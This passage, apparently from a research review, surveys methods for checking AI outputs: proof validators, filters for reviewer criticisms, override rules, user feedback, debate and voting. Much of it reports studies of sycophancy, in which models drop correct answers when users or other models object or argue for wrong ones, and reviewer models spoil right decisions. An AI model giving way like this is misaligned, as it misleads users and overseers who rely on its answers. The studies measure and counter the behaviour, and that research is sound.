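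The table overstates how well both methods perform, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs they then tested it on. In a fairer test, they set the thresholds using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. At the 5% target, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting rejected no proofs, because even a unanimous vote against a proof was too weak as evidence to meet the target. If one proof in 20 were valid, experts would have to read 20 proofs to find each valid one with voting, and between five and six with OSVerify. However, OSVerify's two false rejections in 50 are compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%.

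The validator is still a language model, and a sceptic cannot check its ruling but can check the proposed error if it is specific enough. Hard2Verify's expert annotators had accepted a proof which claims that, if a rectangle is divided into smaller ones and no three of them share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. Placing one rectangle on top of two that stand side by side refutes this, because the vertical cut stops halfway up. Nie and colleagues relabelled that proof and four others as invalid, so counter-evidence corrected the ground truth.

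Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, although the main conclusions survived revision. They don't report how many other objections the experts dismissed, so these cases show that the method finds real errors but not how often it raises false objections.

### Dropping criticisms that fail a check

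A reviewer that looks harder for faults tends to accumulate untested criticisms. In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined one system in which 96.3% of the criticisms of scientific papers had never been confirmed, narrowed or rejected. Their own system, EquiReview-R, re-examines existing criticisms before it looks for new ones.

For each criticism, EquiReview-R records the strongest evidence for it, the strongest evidence against it and what would settle the matter. For example, a claim that researchers used test data to choose their model depends on where the paper describes that choice and whether they consulted the test answers. EquiReview-R may then keep the criticism, reduce it to a complaint about unclear reporting, or drop it. It never hides an unresolved criticism that could overturn a main result.

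On 271 new papers, EquiReview-R reduced *overcritique*, the share of reviews containing a major criticism that should be removed or narrowed, from 15.5% to 8.1%. A version of the older system that used the same amount of computation to generate more criticism had a rate of 17.3%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the evidence check from EquiReview-R, overcritique rose to 14.2%, so the check accounts for most of the improvement. The reviews contained 12.9 criticisms instead of 17.6 but still covered about 95% of the known issues.

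In a separate test with planted faults, EquiReview-R found 95.8% of them and raised false concerns about 3.3% of the clean versions. The computation-matched system found 96.7% and raised false concerns about 10.8%. Evidence should produce this pattern of far fewer false concerns and almost as many faults found.

Three models from the GPT-5.6 family judged which criticisms were justified. The two main judges often disagreed about whether a criticism was major, and all three may make the same errors as the system they assessed. But in three-quarters of the cases where overcritique disappeared, the two main judges agreed on how important the criticism was.

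### Who may overrule

Filtering objections does not settle who makes the final decision. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, compared different rules for when a review counts by applying them to the same reviews. In each of 96 tasks, a model chose one of seven policies for a group of seven imaginary people. The right answer was the policy closest to everybody's preferences overall, among those within a set distance of one protected person's preference. The same model then reviewed the choice in a separate call.

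Under free override, the reviewer's recommendation replaced the original choice whenever the software could read the recommendation. Under the evidence rule, the recommendation replaced the original choice only if the reviewer's record correctly showed that the original choice broke the protected limit and that the replacement stayed within it. A program checked the record against the task data, much as the later prompts in Adversarial Review required a critic to cite code.

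| Right choices out of 96 | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 8 | 4 |
| Free override | 3 (2 repaired, 7 spoiled) | 6 (6 repaired, 4 spoiled) |
| Evidence rule | 9 (1 repaired, 0 spoiled) | 4 (no change) |

The evidence rule prevented all damage in both models, but it did not make Mistral right more often. Mistral had broken the protected limit in only three of its 96 choices. In another 89, it respected the limit but missed the best policy, and the evidence rule did not allow the reviewer to change those. Free override made all four of Mistral's right choices wrong, but it still ended with two more right answers than the evidence rule because there were 92 wrong choices to correct. With so few right answers, that difference could be chance.

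Ali also supplied the original choices to test the rules from known starting points. When all 96 choices were right, free override spoiled 85 of them in each model, and the evidence rule spoiled none. In another set of tasks, about choosing public projects within a budget, free override was much better at improving acceptable but second-best choices. Among the choices in those tasks that broke no limit, the evidence rule did better than free override only if more than 46% were already right for Qwen, or more than 68% for Mistral.

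Giving the reviewer an explicit option to leave a choice alone was not a reliable substitute for the rule. When the models could "retain", "replace" or "escalate" a choice, Qwen retained all 48 right choices but also 19 of the 48 choices that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 right choices with worse ones. Neither model escalated any choice.

Requiring a fuller audit record, which is different from requiring evidence that someone checks, did not reliably help either. Ali made the reviewers copy out how far their recommended policy was from everyone's preferences, the figure they needed to find the best policy. Over 288 reviews under free override, Qwen's right answers fell from 23 to 17. Mistral's rose from 24 to 34, but it broke the protected limit more often, and the software could not read 38 of its responses.

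The models were small and chose from tables, and the program had every figure it needed to check a record. Ali also notes that an evidence rule inherits any flaw in its definition of a violation. An insurer could apply such a rule to a clause about surgery and a discharge letter. The rule would be less suitable for pricing a policy, where a poor decision may break no rule.

### What the user knows

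People who use a system often notice faults that it misses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model plant errors in good answers to difficult questions. For instance, it deleted a condition from a command so that the command would erase every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Other models then tried to improve the answers with and without simulated user feedback. The researchers ran a similar test on real conversations in which users had complained.

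| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The feedback on planted errors explained how to fix them, so some gain was inevitable. Less informative feedback helped less. In a smaller test, Qwen fixed 49% of the errors unaided, 60% when the user said only that something was wrong, 66% when the user identified the problem and 81% when the user explained the solution. Even a bare complaint carried some information, because in this test the user was always right. (Users who are wrong, and persuasive, are a different problem.)

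The models were also poor at recognising when feedback had improved an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two answers was better. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected one in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. An operator who relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgements could conclude that user feedback makes answers worse.

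"Can not detect" is too strong, because the judge preferred the original answer at least 96.6% of the time when the other version differed only by the planted error. It seems to miss the error when the two answers also differ in style and structure, as they do after rewriting. The results from real conversations are also unreliable, because the judge that decided whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators on those conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It agreed closely with them on the planted errors (0.81).

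A user's complaint, like the physiotherapy patient's mention of an operation, is only a challenge, but it shows the reviewer where to look for counter-evidence.

### A worked procedure

Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, put most of these ideas into one procedure. They were building a benchmark for search agents, which answer questions by looking things up, and had to make sure that its answers were correct and complete according to a fixed collection of 553 million documents. Each existing question and answer went through these steps:

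1. An auditor agent breaks the question into separate conditions, finds a passage to support each one and searches for rival answers.
2. If the answer passes, an independent "hunter" agent tries to defeat it by finding a rival answer, a missing item, a conflicting figure or another reading of the question. When the answer is a total or has changed, two hunters search by different routes.
3. A separate verifier reads the passages that the hunter cites, in context, and rules whether they defeat the answer.
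4. If they do, a revision agent gets one attempt at a repair. It searches again for evidence and, if that is not enough, makes the smallest permitted edit to the question or answer. The result goes back to step 1.
5. If the verifier upholds a second refutation, the question is excluded.
6. If no refutation stands, one of the researchers inspects the evidence and accepts the question, sends it back or rejects it.

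The audits found many errors in the original benchmarks. One answer was that eight US states met certain geographical conditions, but Kentucky's lowest point is in the wrong county, so the number was changed to seven. Another was that Margaret Atwood had been shortlisted for the Booker Prize five times, but the documents recorded a further shortlisting in 2019, and the question was dropped. A third was that Louisa May Alcott had two siblings, which left out a brother who lived for two days, so "siblings" was changed to "sisters" to make the answer correct.

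Each rival answer also needs evidence, either that it qualifies or that it fails a particular condition. A search that finds nothing is not evidence for or against a rival, and no answer can be accepted while a plausible rival remains unresolved. Under this rule, an insurer would not treat a missing discharge letter as proof that there was no operation.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues did not measure how many errors the hunters and verifiers removed. They added these checks in October 2026, along with three more datasets and new rules for editing questions, so comparing the results with the earlier version would not isolate the checks' effect. They also acknowledge that no search can rule out a rival answer somewhere in 553 million documents. Benchmark developers can discard questions they cannot settle, and this team kept 423. An insurer has to pay or deny every claim, so it also needs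 a rule for cases where the evidence is inconclusive.

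## Giving way to a wrong challenge

The users in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment were always right, but real users are sometimes wrong. A decision maker *gives way* when it drops a right decision because someone challenged it without refuting it. Researchers usually call this sycophancy, a word that also covers flattery. The insurer's software corrects an error if it pays for the eleventh session because the discharge letter has arrived, but it gives way if there was no operation and it pays because the patient keeps insisting.

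A complaint is still some evidence of an error. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and that patients complain about 60% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. That makes 30 justified complaints and 38 unjustified ones, so 44% of the denials that draw a complaint are wrong, compared with 5% of all denials. A complaint is therefore a good reason to check a denial, but reversing every denial that drew one would correct 30 errors and add 38.

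### Why a flip rate is not enough

The usual measure of giving way is the flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after an objection. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and change 15 answers when challenged. If one changes 15 wrong answers to right ones, it finishes with 95 correct, while the other finishes with 65 if it changes 15 right answers to wrong ones. Both have the same flip rate, so an evaluator has to count the two directions separately, as with repair and damage rates.

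Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did this for commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each trial replayed a question, an answer (usually the model's own), one scripted line from a user and a request to answer again. A control trial deleted the user's line and kept everything else. The effect of the line is the difference between the two:

effect = share of answers changed with the line − share changed without it

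The control matters because some models change their answers even when no one objects, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with about 26% of its answers on the longer arithmetic problems.

Those problems asked the model to follow two counters through many rounds of a small program and say whether one passed a threshold. Two of the six models tested behaved in opposite ways. When a user stated the opposite answer with fair confidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its wrong answers much more often than its right ones, a gap of 51 percentage points. It did so by recalculating; 15% of its replies showed new calculations without an objection, compared with 70% to 91% after most of the polite objections. Haiku changed its right answers more often than its wrong ones, by 16.5 points, usually without showing any work. In one case, it had correctly traced 54 rounds, but after the objection it said it was recalculating,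 showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong value.

A single score also doesn't show which kind of objection changes a model's verdict. In Huang and Zhang's test on 240 short moral scenarios, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed doubt. Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict 3 points more often after an opposite opinion and 15 points more often after doubt. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated. The effects were also about 40 points larger on scenarios where a model's repeated answers were divided. Huang and Zhang do not treat any verdict on these scenarios as correct, so a change is not necessarily an error. Nine of the eleven models they tested ran without extended reasoning, and might have rechecked more often with it.

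### Objections without reasons

The simplest way to test whether a model gives way is to object to its answer without saying what is wrong with it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, September 2026) put trivia questions to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B and responded to every answer with each of four scripted objections: simple doubt, a claim to be an expert, a complaint that the answer was upsetting, and a claim that everyone else disagreed.

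When met with objections, Qwen changed 41.8% of its right answers to wrong ones and Llama changed 43.1%. Llama dropped another 8.2% of its right answers without settling on new ones. The same objections led Qwen to correct only 12.5% of its wrong answers and Llama 14.0%. Some imbalance is natural with open-answer questions, but at these rates, objecting to every answer would lower accuracy if more than about 22% of the answers were right to begin with.

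Simple doubt worked best on Qwen, while the complaint about being upset worked best on Llama, so a test with only one wording could rank either model as the one that gives way more easily. A program that only searched each reply for the right answer missed many of the changes, because a reply such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains "Mars". It understated the share of right answers lost by 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

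These models have about 1.5 billion and 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They are tiny by current standards, so their results can't be used to estimate results for the strongest models.

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, separated telling a model that its answer is wrong from giving it reasons. Their questions were about cause and effect, such as whether a correlation shows that one thing causes another. In a first test, they challenged 20 right answers from each of six models. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 gave up four of its 20 right answers and GPT-4 Turbo gave up one, while the other four models kept all of theirs. The paper also reports losses of 0.5% and 8% after a written critique in the same test, but these figures are impossible with 20 cases because each case is 5% of the total.

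A larger follow-up used about 49 right answers per condition. GPT-4o wrote the critiques from the question and the model's reasoning, without seeing the correct answer. The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo. The last column applies the rates to the model's original accuracy of 87.5%, assuming every answer received the same message.

| Message to GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Resulting accuracy |
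|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 88.8% |
| Told it was incorrect, no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% | 71.0% |
| Critique of its causal reasoning | 55.9% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Similar critique without causal terms | 34.5% | 0% | 91.8% |
| Causal critique, and told it was incorrect | 84.7% | 10.2% | 89.2% |

Telling the model that it had erred caused the losses, and the critique alone caused none. Telling the model this also prompted more corrections, but without a critique it did far more harm than good because most answers were right. An operator who passes objections to a model could therefore leave out any claim that the answer was wrong, since the reviewer usually can't know whether it was.

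Finding no losses among 49 right answers is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 7.3%. A rate that high would cancel nearly all of the gain from the causal critique. A repeat run also found no losses among 49.

GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern. It lost 30% of its right answers when told it was incorrect, 27% when a critique was added to that statement, and none after a critique alone. These figures deserve less weight because GPT-5.2 was marked wrong on about 99% of 1,360 questions in the follow-up, compared with 3.7% two months earlier. That leaves roughly ten right answers, too few for 49 tests, so the other answers tested probably came from the earlier run. GPT-4 Turbo's results are more coherent, but the version tested dates from April 2024.

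### Arguments for a wrong answer

A model may keep a correct answer when a user merely expresses doubt, yet abandon it when given a bad argument. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The researchers first instructed a model to argue for a wrong option. In a new session, a model answered the question normally. If it was right, it then read the argument and answered again. The argument came from either the same model or another one, and the researchers did not tell the model which.

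| Model | Right answers dropped after its own argument | After other models' arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 71.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.3% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20.7% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 15.7% | 13.6% |

These figures are for ten-sentence arguments. For the model's own arguments, averaged over four lengths, the figures ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%. Within the Qwen family, larger models gave way less often, but Llama 3.3 70B gave way far more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B.

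The model receiving the argument accounted for 77% of the variation in results, compared with 12% for the model that wrote it. The three models that were hardest to persuade also wrote the most persuasive wrong arguments. When Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the most effective argument for each question, the average share of right answers that models gave up rose from 50% to 62%, though GPT-5.1's share barely changed.

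Every model gave way more often when told in the prompt that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. The average increase was 7 points, and the largest was 19, for Qwen3.5 4B. This is a risk for any system that shows a model its own past criticism. A model's willingness to argue for a wrong answer poorly predicted whether it would resist such arguments. Llama 3.1 8B refused 41% of the requests to write them but accepted nearly all of the ones it read, while GPT-5.1 refused almost none of the requests.

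The share of right answers lost also varied widely by subject, from 21% in elementary mathematics to 81% in moral disputes. A model can recompute a sum, but there may be a good case for more than one answer to a moral question.

Nikeghbal and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes and had no control condition in which they repeated the question without an argument. The prompt also introduced each argument as reasoning that "supports another choice as correct", which is itself a hint. More important, they challenged only right answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score even though people could not correct its errors.

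Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested both directions. One model drafted an answer with its reasoning, and a second model received the draft along with documents or other material sufficient to answer the question. Across five receiving models and five sets of tasks, the receivers got 2,667 answers right without the draft. Seeing the draft made them miss 297 of these (11%). In 77 of the 82 such errors that Gong and colleagues examined, the receiver adopted the draft's wrong answer.

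Researchers rewrote the drafts to reach the opposite conclusion while keeping much of the cited evidence. On three sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, changing a right conclusion to a wrong one lowered the receiver's accuracy by 36 to 72 points. Correcting a wrong conclusion raised it by 23 to 46 points, although the largest gain rests on only 16 questions. The receiver was also 17 to 43 points less accurate with the corrupted drafts than with no draft.

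In a stricter version, Gong and colleagues changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. GPT-4o mini then lost 12 of 48 right answers on one set of questions and 9 of 81 on another. Kimi K2.6 lost 3 of 49 and 2 of 83. On database queries, three models together lost one of 113.

The receivers often cited the right evidence and followed the draft anyway. In one case, the question was whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter was the director from the United States. According to the documents, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote that its teammate "oddly picks" Wang, then gave the same answer "for consistency".

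Neither telling the receiver to prioritise its evidence nor describing the draft as the unverified output of a tool prevented such losses. Hiding every draft would protect the right answers, but it lost 21 to 25 points on questions where the draft was right. A filter that hid only suspect drafts would help on the database queries, where most drafts were wrong, if at least 66% of the drafts it hid were wrong. On a set where only 13% of drafts were wrong, at least 94% of the hidden drafts would have to be wrong.

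### Recording the evidence first

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, October 2026) proposes that an agent should write down what it has checked before it reads a complaint. This private record lists the main claims behind the work, the evidence for each (such as a passing test), the agent's confidence in each from 0 to 1, and the approaches the agent has already ruled out.

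When a complaint arrives, the agent works out which claims it concerns and leaves the others unchanged. If its confidence in a claim is at least 0.5, the agent keeps the work and asks what failed when the complaint is vague. When the complaint is specific, it checks the reported fault and revises the claim only if it finds an error. If its confidence is below 0.5, the agent fixes the claim in response to a specific complaint, but asks a question first if the complaint could refer to several weak claims.

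Bui tested five Gemini models, from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 4.0 Argon. In one experiment, each model received 15 sound reports or calculations, each with a mistaken complaint, and five flawed ones, each with a valid correction. Without a record, the models together spoiled 41 of the 75 sound ones and fixed 24 of the 25 flawed ones. With a record, they spoiled 9 and fixed 23. The models therefore still acted on valid corrections with a record in this test, and the difference of one fix could easily be chance.

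At these rates, acting on complaints without a record does more harm than good unless at least 36% of the complaints are valid. With a record, the threshold falls to 12%.

Timing made most of the difference. When the models wrote the same record after reading the complaint, they still spoiled 34 of the 75 sound pieces. Bui also found that neither the earlier record nor the rule for using it worked without the other. This is consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that letting a model answer before it read a wrong draft did not protect its right answers. An answer that the model committed to earlier seems to help only if the model also has instructions about what should count against that answer.

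After reviewing computer code, models received a complaint that named no fault. They withdrew 12.2% of their correct approvals when there was no record and 0.02% when there was one. This result also needs qualifying, because under the rule an agent should ask for details when a complaint is vague and the agent's confidence is high. A model that follows the instructions will therefore hardly ever change its verdict here.

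Telling a model to be stubborn also protects its right answers, so a harder test includes valid hints. Bui gave four models 238 mistaken hints and 238 valid ones on difficult exam questions. Stronger instructions to stand firm made the models reject more mistaken hints, but also more valid ones. The record raised the average of the two success rates, for rejecting mistaken hints and accepting valid ones, by 6 to 7 points over no special instructions. For every model, it did at least as well as the best stubbornness prompt.

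The benefit shrank as the models improved. In another review of answers to difficult exam questions, the results were:

| Model | Right answers dropped, without → with record | Final accuracy, without → with record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70.2% → 14.9% | 27.6% → 44.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.2% → 22.5% | 32.5% → 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 35.0% → 12.5% | 53.1% → 56.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.0% → 6.2% | 58.8% → 58.8% |
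| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 7.5% → 6.2% | 68.1% → 63.8% |

Argon, the strongest model, seldom gave way even without a record. Its final score was lower when it kept one, presumably because it corrected fewer of its wrong answers.

A record can lead a model to keep a wrong answer as well as a right one. On financial questions, some of the smaller models made a wrong calculation and kept their first figure even after a helpful hint. Huang and Zhang saw something similar when they gave Sonnet 4.6 a wrong answer to defend. When faced with expressions of doubt, the model was 29 to 41 points less likely to abandon the answer if a full derivation with one false step supported it than if the answer stood alone.

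The method also adds a model call to every turn, and it can commit an agent to unfinished work. To address the second problem, Bui writes a record only when the agent's overall confidence is below 0.9. In coding sessions that mixed valid and mistaken complaints, this used 85% fewer tokens on records than writing one every turn. Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 74% of the real bugs that users reported, compared with 52% without records.

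Simulated users made all the complaints in the interactive tests, and most of the mistaken complaints were brief. Real users often mix good and bad points in one message. Of Bui's 85 main comparisons, 25 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Training on challenges

Another approach is to train the model to judge challenges. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) first measured how two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, responded when other models disputed their answers. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen finished with the right answer 53% of the time and Gemma 25%. When the model was wrong and the challenger right, Qwen finished with the right answer 84% of the time and Gemma 93%. Given the lower rates in the first case, these high rates mostly reflect a habit of agreeing rather than open-mindedness.

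Ordinary training for accuracy improved the models' first answers and left this habit almost unchanged. Abbasloo and Cheng's method has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer, without knowing whether it is right.
3. The model returns to its first role, rules on whether the opposing answer is correct, and only then gives a final answer.

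The opponent has to dispute right and wrong answers alike, so an objection alone is very weak evidence that the model's answer is wrong. The model has to evaluate the content of the objection.

A program calculates the reward by comparing the answers with a reference. The model earns 1 point for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling on the challenge. It loses 0.5 for dropping a right answer or refusing a valid challenge. If its first answer is right and the challenge is wrong, holding firm with a correct ruling earns 2.4 points, while giving way after a wrong ruling earns 0.5. If the first answer is wrong and the challenge is right, accepting the challenge earns 1.4 points and refusing it loses 0.5. The difference is 1.9 points in both cases, so the scoring does not favor either always holding firm or always giving way.

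Against eleven strong challengers that were not used in training, the trained Qwen gave up right answers 25 points less often than versions with ordinary training, and the trained Gemma did so 36 points less often. Abbasloo and Cheng report no loss of accuracy on first answers. When they removed the content of the opposing argument from training, between half and two-thirds of the gain disappeared, which suggests that the models had learned to assess arguments to some extent.

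The reward is designed to keep the models open to valid challenges, but these headline gains reflect only how often the models gave up right answers. A model that had come to reject more challenges, valid or not, would also improve on that measure. Both models accepted most valid challenges before training, so their acceptance rate could have fallen a long way. An operator would need to measure that rate separately before relying on the method.

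Abbasloo and Cheng also found that asking an untrained model to reconsider, or taking a vote among many of its answers, did not produce the same gain. Neither approach gives the model a record of what it had checked before the challenge, so the finding is not evidence against Bui's method. Training requires access to the model's parameters, which operators who rent a commercial model usually lack, while Bui's method needs only a change of prompts.

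## Debate between models compared with voting

In the experiments on giving way, one side argued and the other decided. In multi-agent debate, every model does both. Du and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, and reported that it beat a single answer on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, follow the same steps:

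1. Several models, often copies of one model, answer a question separately.
2. Each reads the others' latest answers and reasoning, then keeps or revises its own answer.
3. The models repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The commonest final answer becomes the decision.

Suppose three copies of the insurer's model assess the physiotherapy claim. Two deny it because of the ten-session limit, and the third finds the clause about surgery. Debate corrects the decision if the others switch to the third copy's answer, but the claim is still denied if the third switches to theirs.

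The instructions in a debate don't necessarily ask for criticism. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), each model receives the others' responses and is asked to use them "as additional advice" when it revises, which is closer to consultation than to dispute.

### What a vote does with the same effort

When three models debate and each answers three times, they produce nine answers, and the procedure ends with a vote. If the debate beats a single answer, the gain may come entirely from the extra answers and the vote. The fair comparison is therefore to collect nine answers independently and take the most common one.

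Suppose the insurer's software decides 100 claims. Each answer has a 70% chance of being right on the 80 straightforward claims and a 40% chance on the 20 with misleading wording. The table gives the expected number of right decisions.

| Claims | One answer | Vote of three | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 straightforward | 56.0 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| 20 misleading | 8.0 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| All 100 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 77.4 |

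On a straightforward claim, a vote of three is right 78.4% of the time, because all three answers are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Voting favors whichever answer the model gives more often, so it raises accuracy on the straightforward claims and lowers it on the misleading ones. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If it comes up 40% of the time and three wrong answers come up 20% each, a vote of three with random tie-breaks is right 44.8% of the time.

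A debate can be more accurate than a vote on the debaters' first answers only if it corrects wrong majorities or settles ties correctly, and does so more often than it overturns correct majorities.

### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues use a mathematical model with three premises to argue that debate does not make the debaters more accurate on average.

1. Each debater assigns a weight to every possible answer. Its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight.
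2. After each round, a debater adds one unit of weight to an answer for every debater that gave it, itself included. The arguments have no other effect.
3. The debaters whose answers it reads believe in the right answer, on average, exactly as strongly as it does. This holds when identical copies all read one another.

Let S be a debater's total weight, p its belief in the right answer and n the number of answers it reads. On average, np of those answers are right, so

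expected new belief = (pS + np)/(S + n) = p

For example, a debater with 7 of its 10 units on the right answer has a belief of 70%. It reads three answers, of which 2.1 are right on average, so its expected belief is (7 + 2.1)/13, which is still 70%. In a particular debate, its belief would rise to 77% if all three were right and fall to 54% if none were. A quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is called a martingale.

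In this example, the model implies that debate makes a vote slightly less accurate. A vote on the three debaters' first answers is right 78.4% of the time. After one exchange, a vote on their new answers is right 78.0% of the time, because the debaters have all moved in the same direction, which is sometimes the wrong one.

The second premise fails when arguments carry information. A debater that quotes the surgery clause gives the others a better reason to switch than one that overlooked it, so a right answer should gain more weight than a wrong one. Choi and colleagues estimated how much such a bias could raise accuracy. They used the answer key to lock in each right answer as soon as a debater gave it. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five rounds, this raised average accuracy on seven tasks from 71% to 83%. A plain vote on the first answers scored 76.9%.

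The correct answers aren't known in real use, so the researchers also steered the debaters towards the majority answer. This brought the average to about 76%, just short of the plain vote. That is unsurprising, since the majority answer adds no information beyond what the vote already used.

The third premise fails when the debaters are different models, because a weak model can gain from reading a strong one's answers while the strong one loses. In an extension, Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief still has the martingale property if all debaters read everyone's answers and start with the same total weight. If their total weights differ, debate can help or harm. Suppose one debater has 90 of its 100 units of weight on the right answer and another has 5 of its 10. After both read each other's answers and their own, their expected beliefs in the right answer are 89.6% and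 53.3%, so the average rises from 70% to 71.5%. The average would fall if the less accurate debater had the greater total weight.

The data fit the theory only in part. Choi and colleagues describe the debaters' average accuracy as essentially flat from the first round of debate to the fifth, although Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. A single Qwen answer was right on 81.4% of arithmetic problems, but the debaters averaged only 54.0% in round 1. The first exchange apparently caused this larger drop, which the theory does not predict.

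Whether debate beat voting in their tests also depended on the task. With Qwen, a vote among five answers scored 76.9% on average, against 73.8% for a two-round debate that used fifteen. The vote's whole lead came from arithmetic (99% against 76%) and school mathematics (94% against 89%). On the other five tasks, the debate did as well or slightly better. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote won on five of the seven tasks.

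Some of debate's earlier success may have come from faulty scoring. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to the school mathematics problems with a method from earlier work, debate beat voting by 75% to 67%. When they told the models to state the final answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 94% to 89%.

### Tests at equal computation

Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open models, from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. They compared a three-round debate among three copies of a model with a vote on nine separate answers. Averaged over four tasks, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, the debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The vote's lead was statistically significant only on questions about everyday knowledge, where the vote scored 80.6% and the debate 78.3%.

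The models generated about as much text in debate as in voting, but in debate they also had to read one another's text. Debate therefore processed 3.4 times as many tokens as voting and took 1.6 times as long. With the number of tokens debate used, voting could have included about 30 answers.

Long debates can also fail because the transcripts exceed the models' input limits. In one comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, debate at first trailed voting by 1.8 points. The transcripts had outgrown the input limits set for five of the models, which then returned empty answers. After the researchers raised the limits, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

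Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) also found, in *The Cost of Consensus*, that copies of a model did worse when they debated than when they had no exchange. Teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered 100 hard multiple-choice questions over three rounds. They were right 60.7% of the time when they debated and 66.7% when each copy revised its answer in isolation. The paper calls isolated revision self-correction, but both methods ended with a vote among the ten copies. Debate used 17,401 tokens per question, compared with 6,170 for isolated revision.

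In a control condition, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems before revising its answer. The copies scored 65.0%, higher than when they read one another's responses to the question.

The individual debaters' repair and damage rates help to explain the loss. After reading the others' answers, Qwen copies corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and lost 12.9% of their right ones. At those rates, gains and losses balance when 59% of the initial answers are right, close to the 57.3% that a single answer achieved. The exchange should therefore have left individual accuracy roughly unchanged, much as in Choi and colleagues' theory. But it made the debaters' answers more alike, and voting adds little when the answers are nearly all the same. On average, 90.1% of a team gave the same final answer, compared with 81.7% of the isolated copies.

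Each copy saw at most 140 tokens of another's reasoning, so the test may understate the value of good arguments that need more space. Llama 3.1 8B showed no significant difference between the two methods. Ministral 3 8B scored far lower in debate on arithmetic with unusually large numbers, at 20.7% compared with 48.3% in isolation.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a single answer, three votes, and a debate between two copies of a model with a moderator. Each method could generate up to 960 tokens per question. Across two models and two tasks, voting was best in two of the four combinations, and debate and the single answer were best in one each. The methods had the same limit but could use very different amounts of it. Where debate won, it generated a median of 518 tokens per question, while voting generated 26.

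Debate scored higher than voting in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from many academic subjects and estimated each method's computing time, including the time to read other answers. With up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer, the best vote scored 68.7%, the best debate 70.0%, and a method called mixture of agents 71.4%.

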